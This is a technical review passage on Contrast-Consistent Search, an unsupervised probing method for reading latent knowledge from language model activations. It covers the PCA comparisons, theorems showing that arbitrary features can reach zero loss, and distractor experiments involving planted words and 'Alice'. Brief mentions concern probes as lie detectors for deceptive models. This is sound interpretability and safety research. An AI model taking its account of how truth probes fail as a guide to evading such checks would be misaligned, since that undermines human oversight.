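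CCS's success on UnifiedQA also depended on which activations it used. It kept its accuracy with encoder activations, but with decoder activations its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as zero-shot accuracy fell. So when CCS uses activations close to the model's output, it can fail along with that output.

### Does CCS only recover the output?

Burns and colleagues used the difference between the encoder and the decoder to argue that CCS does more than recover the model's output. They also ran CCS on every second layer of each model. For T5 and UnifiedQA, middle layers gave better results than layers at the end. If CCS were only recovering the output, the last layer should have worked best, because the model computes its output directly from that layer.

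This is reasonable evidence that CCS can use information from before the output is fixed. But it doesn't rule out Christiano's explanation, because a model may start computing its likely output well before the last layer.

In a more direct test, Burns and colleagues made the model's output nearly useless. They took a version of DeBERTa without the MNLI fine-tuning, trained only to fill in masked words, and gave it Amazon reviews with no words masked. The model's most likely output at each position is then usually the word already there. They also put the label before the review instead of after it, so there was no particular reason for the last token's output to concern sentiment. CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy, about the same as with the fine-tuned model and ordinary prompts, while a calibrated prediction based on the last token's output reached 71.6%.

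CCS clearly did not need a useful output at that position. But the test covered one model, one wording and one of the easiest datasets, and the output was poor because the experimenters had prompted the model in an unsuitable way. The same model might have answered correctly with a masked word in the right place. The result therefore shows that CCS can find information that one way of prompting the model misses, which is weaker than showing that it can find information that no prompt would elicit.

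### Transfer between datasets

A probe trained on a single dataset might learn a quirk of that dataset, such as how its questions are worded. To check, Burns and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on every other one. Probes often worked nearly as well on new datasets as on their own, even when the answers changed from "Positive" and "Negative" to "Yes" and "No". Training on Amazon reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8%, 0.6 points higher than training and testing on the same dataset. They suggest that correct and incorrect answers differ more clearly in the activations when the task is easy, which would make the direction easier to find.

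"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" concludes that models may have a representation of truth common to many tasks. A probe that had learned only features specific to Amazon reviews would be unlikely to sort news topics correctly.

But the choice of sign complicates this conclusion. If Burns and colleagues applied their usual rule for choosing it, a probe could rate correct answers high on Amazon and low on RTE and still count as accurate on both. Such a probe would separate correct from incorrect answers on each task without placing them on a single scale from false to true. A stricter test would fix the sign on the first dataset and keep it for the rest.

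Roger found some further evidence for a common direction by training one CCS probe on all the datasets that a given model could solve. Its accuracy was not significantly lower than that of probes trained separately on each dataset. CCS is therefore unlikely to be finding an unrelated trick for each dataset, though Roger adds that the shared feature may not be the model's beliefs.

### Training on very few pairs

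Burns and colleagues also tested how much data CCS needs. They trained probes on 1, 2, 4 and more contrast pairs, drawing 32 samples of each size and averaging the results. Results varied a lot between datasets, and more pairs helped, but CCS often did well with few pairs and sometimes with just one. They took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature in the activations and therefore easy to find. Two simpler clustering methods came within about one point of CCS on average, which also suggests that truth is easy to find.

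These tests were easier than the number of model-dataset pairs suggests, because for each pair the researchers trained CCS on the prompt wording with the highest zero-shot accuracy. Finding that wording requires knowing the correct answers.

The result for a single pair is also hard to interpret. With only one pair, each vector equals its own mean, so centring leaves only zeros and training cannot improve the probe's direction. Either the means came from a larger set of questions, or the probe kept its starting direction. The first is more likely because *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* reports that the code normalised the activations before splitting the data into training and test sets. In that case, the probe was trained on one pair but also relied on averages over hundreds of unlabelled questions, including the test questions.

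### What accuracy leaves open

All these results measure whether CCS gives the correct answer, but Huben objected that the aim was to find out what the model knows. If the model is mistaken, for example because it has learned a common misconception, a perfect method for reading its knowledge would return the mistake and be marked wrong. A high score is therefore good evidence for CCS only on questions where the model probably knows the answer. Huben also worried that a method tested on factual questions might do worse on questions about a model's own intentions, which matter more for safety.

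Burns himself listed several things that he did not think the experiments had shown:

- that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense
- that CCS can tell what a model believes from what a person would say
- that CCS can recover knowledge that people lack
- that future models will represent truth in a simple way on questions no person can answer
- that CCS would detect lies from a model that is actively deceptive
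- that CCS is reliable enough for practical use

He acknowledged that CCS still sometimes did no better than chance, and that it seemed less consistent on autoregressive models for reasons he did not understand. But he claimed that a method without labels could distinguish true answers from false ones with surprisingly high accuracy, sometimes even when the model's output was unreliable. Before the experiments, he had not been sure that it would beat chance.

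## Is the consistency condition what makes CCS work?

Burns and colleagues designed CCS around the claim that truth satisfies consistency conditions that few other features of a language model are likely to satisfy. If that explains why CCS works, methods that leave out those conditions should do noticeably worse. They tested two such methods, and both performed nearly as well as CCS.

### Simpler methods on the same contrast pairs

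Both methods use the same contrast pairs and centred activations as CCS, but not its loss. They work with the difference between the two vectors in each pair, φ̃(*x*⁺) − φ̃(*x*⁻). PCA on differences finds the direction along which these difference vectors vary most, and the answer is "Yes" or "No" depending on whether a pair's projection onto that direction is positive or negative. Bimodal salience search instead finds a direction along which the differences form two separate clusters.

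| Model | CCS | PCA on differences | Bimodal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 59.9 | 60.7 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 78.3 | 79.3 |
| Mean of these five | 71.2 | 69.2 | 69.8 |
| T0 (left out of the mean) | 77.6 | 58.9 | 76.7 |

All figures are percentages. On average over the five models, CCS leads PCA by 2.0 points and bimodal search by 1.4.

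Scott Emmons argued in 2023 that CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning, and that the consistency loss adds little. Farquhar and colleagues cite his comparison, in which two simpler methods, PCA and bimodal search, are 97–98% as accurate as CCS, and they report largely similar results from their own experiments. These percentages slightly understate the difference, because random guessing would be 70% as accurate as CCS. PCA achieves about 91% of CCS's improvement over the 50% chance baseline, and bimodal search about 93%.

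The pairs matter so much because subtracting one vector in a pair from the other cancels most of what has nothing to do with the answer. If the model represents whether an answer is correct, that representation is likely to be a large part of what remains after centring, and almost any method that looks for the main pattern will find it.

The exception is T0, on which PCA did 18.7 points worse than CCS and varied much more in accuracy between wordings. T0's inflated zero-shot accuracy is a weaker reason to leave it out here, since all three methods use the same activations. Including T0 increases the gap between CCS and PCA from 2.0 to 4.8 points, while the gap between CCS and bimodal search barely changes, from 1.4 to 1.3. So the direction of greatest variance is sometimes the wrong one, but bimodal search can find a better one without the CCS loss.

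Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods on three language models: T5-11B, an instruction-tuned version of T5-11B, and the autoregressive model Chinchilla-70B. On Chinchilla with ordinary prompts, PCA matched or beat CCS across the layers they tested. At the layer they used for their main experiments, its results also varied less between random starts. K-means, which divides the difference vectors into two clusters, performed much like PCA.

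They also checked whether CCS and PCA give the same answers. Two methods with accuracies *a* and *c* would agree by chance on a fraction

*ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

of the questions if their errors were independent. For two methods that are each 90% accurate, this is 82%. For two that are each 70% accurate, it is 58%. CCS and PCA agreed more often than this in every comparison, with the CCS figures averaged over ten random starts. Farquhar and colleagues take this as support for Emmons's view that the consistency condition does little.

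The evidence is weaker than it sounds because it only shows that the errors of CCS and PCA are not independent. Some questions are harder than others for any method that reads the same activations, so even two quite different probes would tend to make the same mistakes. A comparison with a supervised probe would be more informative. If CCS agreed with PCA much more than with a supervised probe of similar accuracy, the two unsupervised methods would probably be using the same feature.

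### PCA on differences also rewards opposite answers

A good reply to the argument from PCA is that PCA on differences favours a form of negation consistency even without an explicit consistency term, as EleutherAI shows.

Take any direction of length one. Let *A* be the score it gives to the "Yes" text of a pair, and *B* the score it gives to the "No" text. PCA on differences chooses the direction for which *A* − *B* varies most across the pairs, and

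Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles the confidence term of CCS. The third term is large and positive when *A* and *B* are negatively correlated, meaning that a high score for "Yes" goes with a low score for "No". Similarly, a consistent person who confidently asserts a statement is unlikely to assert its negation. Among directions with the same total variance, PCA on differences therefore picks the one where the two answers are most strongly opposed.

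Some invented scores show how the terms combine:

| Pattern | Scores (*A*, *B*) | Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) | −2Cov(*A*, *B*) | Var(*A* − *B*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unrelated | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Equal | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Same sign, different size | (3, 1), (−3, −1) | 10 | −6 | 4 |

A direction that records only the topic gives both texts the same score, so PCA ignores it. But PCA doesn't require consistency, as the last row shows. The scores in that row rate both answers true or both false, yet PCA ranks the direction equally with the perfectly consistent one in the first row, because the scores' larger variance offsets their positive correlation. CCS does distinguish the two directions. If the probe turns these scores into probabilities with *b* = 0, the consistency term is zero for the first row and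 about 0.47 for the last.

CCS also answers according to the sign of *A* − *B*, so the consistency term can improve accuracy only by leading training to a better direction.

Because CCS and PCA both reward opposite scores, comparing them can't show that consistency is irrelevant, but it does show that the particular loss Burns and colleagues designed is mostly unnecessary. Two other results suggest that large variance matters more than strict consistency. Schouten and Bloem's probes kept most of their accuracy without the consistency term but lost much of it without the confidence term. In VINC-S, a later EleutherAI method that weights variance and consistency separately, the consistency term lowered average performance across all layers.

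### Any yes-no feature can satisfy the loss

Even if PCA and CCS both use consistency, it may not single out truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about this.

The first concerns an arbitrary feature *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to every question. It need not have anything to do with the right answer. Define a probe by

*p*(*x*⁺) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*(*q*)

This probe has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible, and its answer to each question is *h*(*q*). The proof consists of putting these probabilities into the loss:

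- Consistency: [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0.
- Confidence: min{*h*, 1 − *h*}² = 0, because *h* is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers is 0.
- Averaged answer: ½[*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))] = *h*.

Suppose *h* is 1 when a question mentions an animal that lives in water, and the questions ask whether various animals are mammals:

| Question | *h* | *p* of "Yes" text | *p* of "No" text | Loss | Answer | Correct? |
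|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| Are sharks mammals? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Are dolphins mammals? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The probe's answers are perfectly confident and consistent, but they track where the animals live rather than whether they are mammals. Reversing the probe's sign would give two correct answers instead of one, but the answers would still track habitat.

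The second theorem covers probes with imperfect loss. For any probe *p* and any other set of answers *g* to the questions, there is a probe that gives exactly the answers in *g* and has the same loss as *p*. It replaces both of *p*'s probabilities with one minus their value wherever *p*'s answer differs from *g*.

In the cat question, for example, probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" become 0.1 and 0.8. The pairs add up to 1.1 and 0.9, so both miss 1 by the same amount and have the same consistency loss. The theorem uses a symmetrised loss, whose confidence term depends on the two probabilities and their complements. These are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8 both before and after the change, so the confidence term also stays the same. The total loss is 0.02 in each case, but the answer has changed from "Yes" to "No".

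This extends the sign ambiguity from reversing all of a probe's answers to reversing its answers on any subset of questions. With *n* questions, all 2ⁿ possible sets of answers can have the same loss. A few known answers would be enough to choose between a probe and its reverse, but not among all these sets.

Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorems prove that these probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. The water feature, for example, has the same value for "Are sharks mammals? Yes" and "Are sharks mammals? No", so a direction that represents only this feature scores the two texts equally. To produce the probabilities in the table, a linear probe needs a direction that represents the combination of the feature and the answer, and the model may have no use for that combination.

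Burns and colleagues could therefore accept both theorems and keep their original claim, which was about the features a language model is likely to contain. But the theorems remove one argument for CCS by showing that a low loss is not in itself a reason to think a probe has found truth. The probe that CCS finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues see no robust argument that these favour knowledge. They tested this by planting other features in the prompts.

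### What a linear probe can fit

We can use linear algebra, without any experiment, to work out how much the restriction to linear probes helps on the training questions. Suppose there is one prompt wording, *n* contrast pairs, and activations of width *d*.

Centring makes the *n* "Yes" vectors add up to zero, and likewise the *n* "No" vectors. We also assume that no other linear relation holds among these 2*n* vectors, which is possible when *d* is at least 2*n* − 2. For the 600 training pairs that Burns and colleagues took from most datasets, 2*n* − 2 is 1,198, well below the 4,096 width of GPT-J's activations.

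Under this assumption, some θ gives the 2*n* vectors any scores we like, as long as the "Yes" scores add up to zero and the "No" scores add up to zero. Now choose any labeling of the questions that uses both labels. It can be random. Say it labels *m* questions "yes" and the other *n* − *m* "no". Set *b* = 0, pick a positive number *T*, and assign these scores:

| Label given to the question | Score of "Yes" text | Score of "No" text |
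|---|---|---|
| "yes" (*m* questions) | *T*/*m* | −*T*/*m* |
| "no" (*n* − *m* questions) | −*T*/(*n* − *m*) | *T*/(*n* − *m*) |

The "Yes" scores add up to *m* · *T*/*m* − (*n* − *m*) · *T*/(*n* − *m*) = *T* − *T* = 0. The "No" scores are the same numbers with the opposite sign, so they also add up to zero. A suitable θ therefore exists. The consistency term is zero because the two scores in each pair are opposite, and the confidence term approaches zero as *T* grows. With 300 questions under each label and *T* = 1,500, every score is 5 or −5, every probability is about 0.993 or 0.007, and the loss is about 0.00004.

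A linear probe can thus get as close as we like to zero loss on any labeling of the 600 questions except the two in which every label is the same. There are 2⁶⁰⁰ − 2 labelings it can fit this way, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. Centring rules out the other two, because answering "Yes" to everything with confidence would require *b* to be both positive, so that the "Yes" texts get high scores on average, and negative, so that the "No" texts get low ones.

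Wider activations make this easier if the amount of data stays the same. The argument holds for up to (*d* + 2)/2 pairs, which is 513 at a width of 1,024, 2,049 at 4,096 and 4,097 at 8,192. Larger models usually have wider activations, so using the same 600 pairs with a larger model usually gives the probe more freedom. Adding more pairs, which need no labels, corrects for this.

This argument doesn't cover two features of the original experiments. First, UnifiedQA's activations have only 1,024 dimensions, too few for the guarantee to hold with 600 pairs. Many labelings may still reach a low loss, because that requires large scores with the right signs, not exact values. Second, Burns and colleagues trained each probe on about nine wordings at once, or about 5,400 pairs, far more than the guarantee covers even for GPT-J. But different wordings of a question probably have similar activations,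 so they constrain the probe less than the same number of unrelated questions would.

The argument also doesn't establish how accurate CCS will be on new questions. A supervised linear probe of the same width could fit random labels on 600 questions just as easily, yet supervised probes trained on the correct labels averaged 83.7% on test questions, so being able to fit any labeling doesn't prevent a method from learning something useful. But supervised training supplies the labels, whereas CCS has to find a labeling itself, and its loss does little to favor one over another.

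Something else must therefore explain CCS's accuracy, most likely the length of θ that each labeling requires. If true and false texts lie at +2 and −2 along some direction, a θ of length 2.5 is enough for scores of ±5. If an arbitrary labeling separates the texts by only ±0.1, θ needs a length of 50 for the same scores. Weight decay discourages long vectors, and limited training steps make them harder to reach, so CCS will tend to find a labeling that corresponds to a large difference in the activations. PCA on differences finds large differences directly, which would explain why the two methods do about equally well.

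This account also fits Roger's finding that CCS probes were often confident but inconsistent on new questions. Because a probe can reach a low loss on its training questions in so many ways, it may not be consistent on others. Roger recommends more data or stronger regularisation to make probes consistent on new questions.

### Twenty probes instead of one

Burns had suggested that a model would represent only a few truth-like features, so that a small amount of extra information would identify the model's beliefs among them. Roger tested this in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* with a procedure he calls Recursive CCS, based on an idea of Nora Belrose's:

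1. Train a CCS probe in the usual way.
2. Train another, requiring its direction to be at right angles to the first.
3. Continue, with each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones.

He ran it for 20 rounds on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. When he trained the probes on all of a model's datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds, with a smaller drop on UnifiedQA than on GPT-J. The first UnifiedQA probe was 92% accurate and the second was 91% accurate.

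Roger concluded that at least 20 directions were candidates for the one that represents the model's beliefs. He added that combinations of these directions often worked too, based on earlier experiments that he did not include in the post. He therefore argued that choosing the right direction would take at least 20 bits of information.

Burns replied that the probes might all be doing the same thing. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a thousand-dimensional space, many different planes will separate them. Being at right angles does not imply that the 20 probes use "completely different information", which is how Roger's summary describes them. In an example Roger gave in the discussion, every true text lies at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false text at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate separates the texts perfectly and is at right angles to all the others, but they all give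 the same answers.

Roger measured only the probes' accuracy, but how often they disagree matters more. Whenever two probes disagree, one of them must be wrong, so probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% can disagree on at most 17% of the tested questions. They could still disagree much more on questions that no person can answer, which is where the choice between them would matter.

Another of Roger's experiments seemed to support Burns. Roger computed the mean activations of the true texts and of the false texts, then removed the direction between these means from all the activations. Accuracy fell to about 50% for both CCS and supervised probes. Burns suggested that if a single direction holds all the information a linear probe can use, there may be only one truth-like feature.

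But removing that direction gives the true and false texts the same mean, which leaves a linear probe little information for telling them apart, however many features there were at first. One commenter on Roger's post showed this with artificial data in which two independent dimensions each predicted the right answer. Removing the one direction between the means left no linear classifier with decent accuracy. Roger answered that this isn't guaranteed, because a few outliers can equalise the means while leaving most of the texts separable. Even so, the experiment would probably have come out the same way with one truth-like feature or several. It does show that CCS fails to find the direction that carries all the linear information, and Burns agreed that CCS is unsuitable for experiments that remove a feature from a model.

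Roger also found that CCS usually arrives at a similar direction from different random starts, at least on datasets where it is accurate. He considers even a cosine similarity of 0.4 quite large in spaces of this size. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.03. Training therefore tends to find similar probes among the many with low loss, as one would expect if it favours large differences in the activations.

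### What random probes suggest about prominence

Roger's random, untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, which gives an idea of how large the difference between correct and incorrect answers can be.

Roger described CCS as better than random, but "not by a huge margin". Burns objected that going from 75% to 95% accuracy is a fivefold improvement, since it cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, because UnifiedQA's training should make the correct answer especially prominent. But he agreed that future work should use random probes as a baseline, and he took their success as further evidence that accurate directions can be easy to find.

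A rough calculation shows how prominent the correct answer would have to be. Suppose the truth of the answer shifts the difference vector back and forth along one direction, while all other variation is spread over many directions. Let *r*² be the variance due to truth divided by all the other variance. A random direction with the better sign is then correct, on average, in a fraction

½ + (1/π) · arctan(*r*)

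of cases. If truth accounts for 1% of the total variance, this is about 53%. It reaches 75% when *r* = 1, so that truth accounts for half of the total variance. Real activations are less tidy than this, but 75% is hard to explain unless correct and incorrect answers differ a great deal in the activations. On such a dataset PCA can hardly miss the right direction, and CCS needs little help from its consistency term. Success on easy datasets therefore says little about what CCS would do where truth is less prominent.

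### Consistent answers that are not true

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) questioned CCS on both experimental and philosophical grounds in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They assumed, for the sake of argument, that language models have beliefs, then tested CCS and a supervised method by Azaria and Mitchell on LLaMA 30b, an autoregressive model with roughly five times as many parameters as GPT-J. Both methods failed to generalise "in very basic ways". According to Farquhar and colleagues, CCS sometimes learned features in these tests that were uncorrelated with truth.

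This is the experimental counterpart of the first theorem. A linear probe trained in the ordinary way on a real model can learn a feature unrelated to the right answers. The experiments used only one model, so they don't show how often this happens, and Burns had already described CCS as less consistent on that type of model. The supervised method also failed to generalise, so the lack of labels can't be the whole explanation.

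Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that such methods are unlikely to succeed even if models do have beliefs. For CCS, their reason is that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has identified truth. For example, a probe could track what most people believe. If most people think the answer to a question is "Yes", they don't also think it is "No", so this probe could have a CCS loss close to zero even though it would be wrong about any common misconception.

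Stronger logical conditions would rule out some alternatives. A probe for the water feature would probably fail a test that joins statements with "and", because the animals' habitat doesn't determine the joined statement's truth value in the way the test requires. But a set of beliefs can be logically consistent and still be false, and Farquhar and colleagues expect that features representing other people's beliefs would also pass added consistency tests. They compare this to an earlier machine learning result, that unsupervised methods seemingly cannot identify the separate factors behind a dataset.

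The philosophical argument shows only that CCS is not guaranteed to work. It could still be reliable if truth happens to be the most prominent feature that satisfies its conditions. Experimenters can check whether this is so on questions with known answers. But when nobody knows the answers, a probe for the truth and a probe for a consistent but mistaken opinion could have the same loss, and there would be no labels to tell them apart.

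## What does CCS find when another feature is more prominent than truth?

CCS often finds the more prominent feature instead of truth. Farquhar and colleagues planted features in the prompts, such as a random word or a fictional character's opinion, and checked whether the probes predicted the planted feature or the correct answer. They used film reviews from IMDb, yes-no questions from BoolQ and topic questions from DBpedia, all of which Burns and colleagues had also used. They tested T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions) and Chinchilla-70B.

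Each experiment compares an ordinary prompt with a modified one. For both, the researchers trained CCS probes from 50 random starts, then ran PCA on differences and k-means using the same activations. When they planted a feature at random, they measured how often each method matched the correct answer and how often it matched the planted feature. The planted feature is unrelated to the correct answer, so a probe that always matches one will match the other only about half the time.

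### A random word at the end of the prompt

The ordinary prompt for film reviews gives the review and then labels its sentiment "positive" or "negative". The modified prompt adds the same word to the end of both texts in a contrast pair, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half.

With the ordinary prompt, all three methods classified the reviews accurately from Chinchilla's activations. With the extra words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Although the CCS probes differed only in their starting values, they split into two groups. Many identified the word with 100% accuracy, and the others did not.

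The result varied with the model and the dataset:

| Model | Film reviews | Yes-no questions | Topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla-70B | PCA and k-means follow the word; CCS splits | Roughly the same, but accuracy is modest even without the words | PCA and k-means stay correct; CCS splits between the topic and the word |
| T5-11B | Similar to Chinchilla, with lower accuracy | Similar to Chinchilla, with lower accuracy | All three methods are near chance |
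| T5-FLAN-XXL | More resistant, but some CCS probes follow the word | More resistant, but some CCS probes follow the word | More resistant, but some CCS probes follow the word |

PCA still found the correct choice on the topic questions because that choice accounted for more of the variation in Chinchilla's activations than the word did.

These failures count against CCS only if the activations still encoded the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues report that a supervised probe worked well in all their experiments, but they measured its accuracy on the same examples they trained it on, so it could have memorised the labels. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) give better evidence in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They repeated the film-review experiment with other random words on Mistral-7B, an autoregressive model a tenth the size of Chinchilla, and tested on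 separate examples. The supervised probe reached 94% accuracy, which shows that the activations still clearly encoded the sentiment, but CCS and PCA missed it, reaching only 53% and 51%.

### How a shared word can satisfy the loss

"Banana" is the same for both texts of a pair, like the water feature in the mammal example, so a linear probe can detect it only in combination with the label.

Laurito and colleagues explain how such combinations can mislead CCS. Suppose a direction is high when "positive" goes with "Banana" or "negative" goes with "Shed", and low otherwise:

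| End of the text | Probe's output | CCS's answer for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | "positive" |
| negative. Banana | 0 | "positive" |
| positive. Shed | 0 | "negative" |
| negative. Shed | 1 | "negative" |

CCS answers "positive" for every review followed by "Banana" and "negative" for every review followed by "Shed", yet each contrast pair has a loss of zero, as in Farquhar's first theorem.

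Centring doesn't remove this combination. In both the "positive" and "negative" groups, half of the texts end with "Banana" and half with "Shed", so the combination has the same average in each group. Laurito and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent such combinations along separate directions, even for pairs of features with no obvious connection.

CCS can't exclude all combinations of this kind, because correctness is one of them. "Positive" is correct after a favourable review and "negative" after an unfavourable one, so a direction for correctness also has to combine the label with something else in the prompt.

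### Alice's stated opinion

Farquhar and colleagues accept that a dataset is unlikely to contain anything as blatant as "Banana". They next planted an opinion about the question itself. The modified prompt describes Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. The review is followed by her opinion of it, randomly set to positive or negative, and then by the question "What do you think?" The two texts of the pair complete the reply "I think it is" with different labels.

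CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion accurately on Chinchilla but failed to predict the review's sentiment. This time the CCS probes did not split into two groups. The researchers found the problem at every layer they tested, and saw a similar pattern on the other two datasets and on T5-11B.

A single mention of Alice's opinion was enough to make the probes follow her on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but not on T5-FLAN-XXL. The researchers therefore repeated her opinion in several wordings, such as "She says it's clearly positive." They varied the number of mentions from zero to seven. With five, the probes on T5-FLAN-XXL mostly followed Alice, although the CCS probes were again more divided than on the other models. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made the model more robust. The comparison with T5-11B supports them, since the two models have the same design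 and about the same number of parameters, but it is only one pair of models.

Laurito and colleagues also found a weaker effect when they repeated the experiment. On Mistral-7B, CCS averaged 56% accuracy on sentiment, compared with 68% for PCA and 85% for a supervised probe. Most CCS probes were near chance on sentiment, but only a few tracked Alice's opinion. A distracting feature can therefore stop CCS from finding the correct answer even when CCS doesn't find that feature either. On five other models of similar size or smaller, Alice's opinion often distracted the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

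The wording of the prompt may account for part of the effect. If everyone always copies Alice, then her opinion is presumably the most likely continuation of "I think it is", and it is also true within the story. A prompt that mentioned Alice without presenting her as an authority would better test how easily an opinion can distract CCS.

### Alice's opinion or two matching words?

Farquhar and colleagues concede in a footnote that the probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt were the same, rather than Alice's opinion.

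Suppose Alice thinks a review is positive. The text that ends with "positive" repeats the word used for her opinion, and the text that ends with "negative" doesn't. If Alice thinks the review is negative, the reverse is true. Exactly one text in every pair contains a match, so a probe that detects matching words can have a CCS loss of zero. This probe will always give Alice's answer, and it doesn't need to represent Alice, opinions or films to do so.

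The experiment with repeated opinions can't distinguish between the two explanations, because every added sentence also repeats the word "positive" or "negative". A prompt in which Alice loved the film, or walked out of it, would convey her opinion without either label. If the probes still predicted her opinion, word matching could not be the reason.

Under either explanation, the result shows that CCS can miss the sentiment of a review even when a supervised probe finds it. But the argument about simulated characters in future models depends on the stronger claim that CCS can return someone else's belief. If CCS found a probe for repeated words, the result would give little support to that claim.

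### Alice's rule about companies

Another experiment did not state how Alice would answer the final question. Farquhar and colleagues showed the model three worked examples in which Alice chose the topic of a short text. In the ordinary prompt, she answered all three correctly. The modified prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company", and she answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company. The model then saw a new text and two numbered choices, with either "Choice 1" or "Choice 2" filled in as Alice's answer.

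Half of the test questions were about companies and half were about the other thirteen topics. The researchers chose each probe's sign using only the other topics, so that this choice could not hide wrong answers about companies.

On Chinchilla with the modified prompt, the predictions of almost half the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers about companies, while the rest were correct. Nearly all the probes did well on the other topics, so the failures were mostly specific to companies. PCA and k-means predictions about companies remained correct, although Alice's rule was also a visible source of variation in a plot of the activations.

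Matching words can't explain this result as easily, because the prompt never states Alice's choice for the new text. But the correct answer is less clear than in the film-review experiments, because CCS classifies a statement about what Alice says. If she always answers wrongly about companies, then "Alice says 'Choice 1'" is true when choice 1 is the wrong topic. A probe that gives her answer may be tracking the truth of that sentence, even though the experimenter marks it wrong. The probe fails to identify the topic, but this is weaker evidence than the film-review results that it represents something other than truth.

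The other two models did not show the same split. On T5-FLAN-XXL, CCS was highly accurate on both kinds of question with either prompt. Farquhar and colleagues suspected that repeating Alice's view would change this, but did not test it. On T5-11B, CCS was about 60% accurate on the other topics and much more accurate on companies, even with the ordinary prompt. They interpreted this as a sign that the probe had mostly learned to tell companies from everything else. Half of the questions were about companies, so the make-up of the dataset was enough to produce a competing feature.

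Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the Chinchilla result on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes stayed accurate about companies, a few were near chance, and none followed Alice's rule. The models' own answers often did follow it, and zero-shot accuracy on company questions fell from 96% to 39% on Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% on Llama-3-8B. So on Mistral-7B, CCS did what its designers hoped and kept returning the correct answer after the prompt had changed the model's output. Laurito and colleagues think model size most likely explains the difference from Chinchilla, because the smaller model did not represent Alice's rule as clearly as the correct choice. They did not test a model of Chinchilla's size, so other differences between the models could also be responsible.

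### Why probes with different starting values disagree

A simplified case shows how the starting values can decide what CCS finds. Suppose the centred activations contain only two features, at right angles to each other: a planted one with strength *s* and the correct answer with strength *t*. For each question, let *a* be +1 or −1 according to the planted feature, and let *b* be +1 or −1 according to the correct answer. Then

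score of the "Yes" text = *aU* + *bV*

score of the "No" text = −(*aU* + *bV*)

Here *U* is *s* times the component of θ along the planted feature, and *V* is *t* times its component along the correct answer. When the probe's constant *b* is zero, the two scores are always opposite, so the consistency term is zero for every θ. Only the confidence term matters, and it is lower when the scores are larger in magnitude.

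The planted feature decides every answer if *U* is larger than *V* in absolute value, and the correct answer does if *V* is larger. When their absolute values are equal, they cancel on half of the questions, so those questions get probabilities of 0.5 and a high loss. These starting points separate two regions of lower loss.

On either side of the ridge, the questions with the smallest scores have the steepest loss. Training can increase those scores by making the larger of *U* and *V* larger still and shrinking the other. It therefore moves away from the ridge, and whichever feature had more influence at the start takes over. If θ is equally likely to start in any direction, the share of probes that end up following the planted feature is

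(2/π) · arctan(*s*/*t*)

PCA on differences has no such dependence on the start, since it simply chooses the stronger feature.

| Strength of planted feature relative to truth (*s*/*t*) | CCS probes that follow the planted feature | Does PCA follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | No |
| 0.9 | 47% | No |
| 2 | 70% | Yes |
| 10 | 94% | Yes |

This reproduces the main pattern on Chinchilla. In the company experiment, PCA answered correctly while almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice, as one would expect if her rule were slightly weaker than the correct choice. With films, the CCS probes no longer split, so her stated opinion would have to be much stronger than the sentiment of the review.

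Real activations contain many more features than the simplified case, and the random-word experiment shows the limits of that case. The probes that missed "Banana" and "Shed" also classified sentiment at chance, so they may have followed a third feature. One candidate is a direction that is high for correct labels before "Banana" and for incorrect labels before "Shed", which would match the word only half the time and the sentiment only half the time.

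The simplified case also suggests why CCS favours prominent features even without weight decay, which Farquhar and colleagues had switched off. A stronger feature is more likely to have the larger influence at the start of training, so CCS can favour it without a penalty on the length of θ.

After the same amount of training, a probe that follows the stronger feature tends to have larger scores and a lower loss. Keeping only the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, would therefore make CCS behave more like PCA. This might have selected a probe that answered correctly in the company experiment, but it would probably have selected one that detected "Banana" in the random-word experiment.

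### Three wordings of a TruthfulQA prompt

The fourth experiment planted nothing. Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and changed only the instructions before each question:

- The default wording gave a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false.
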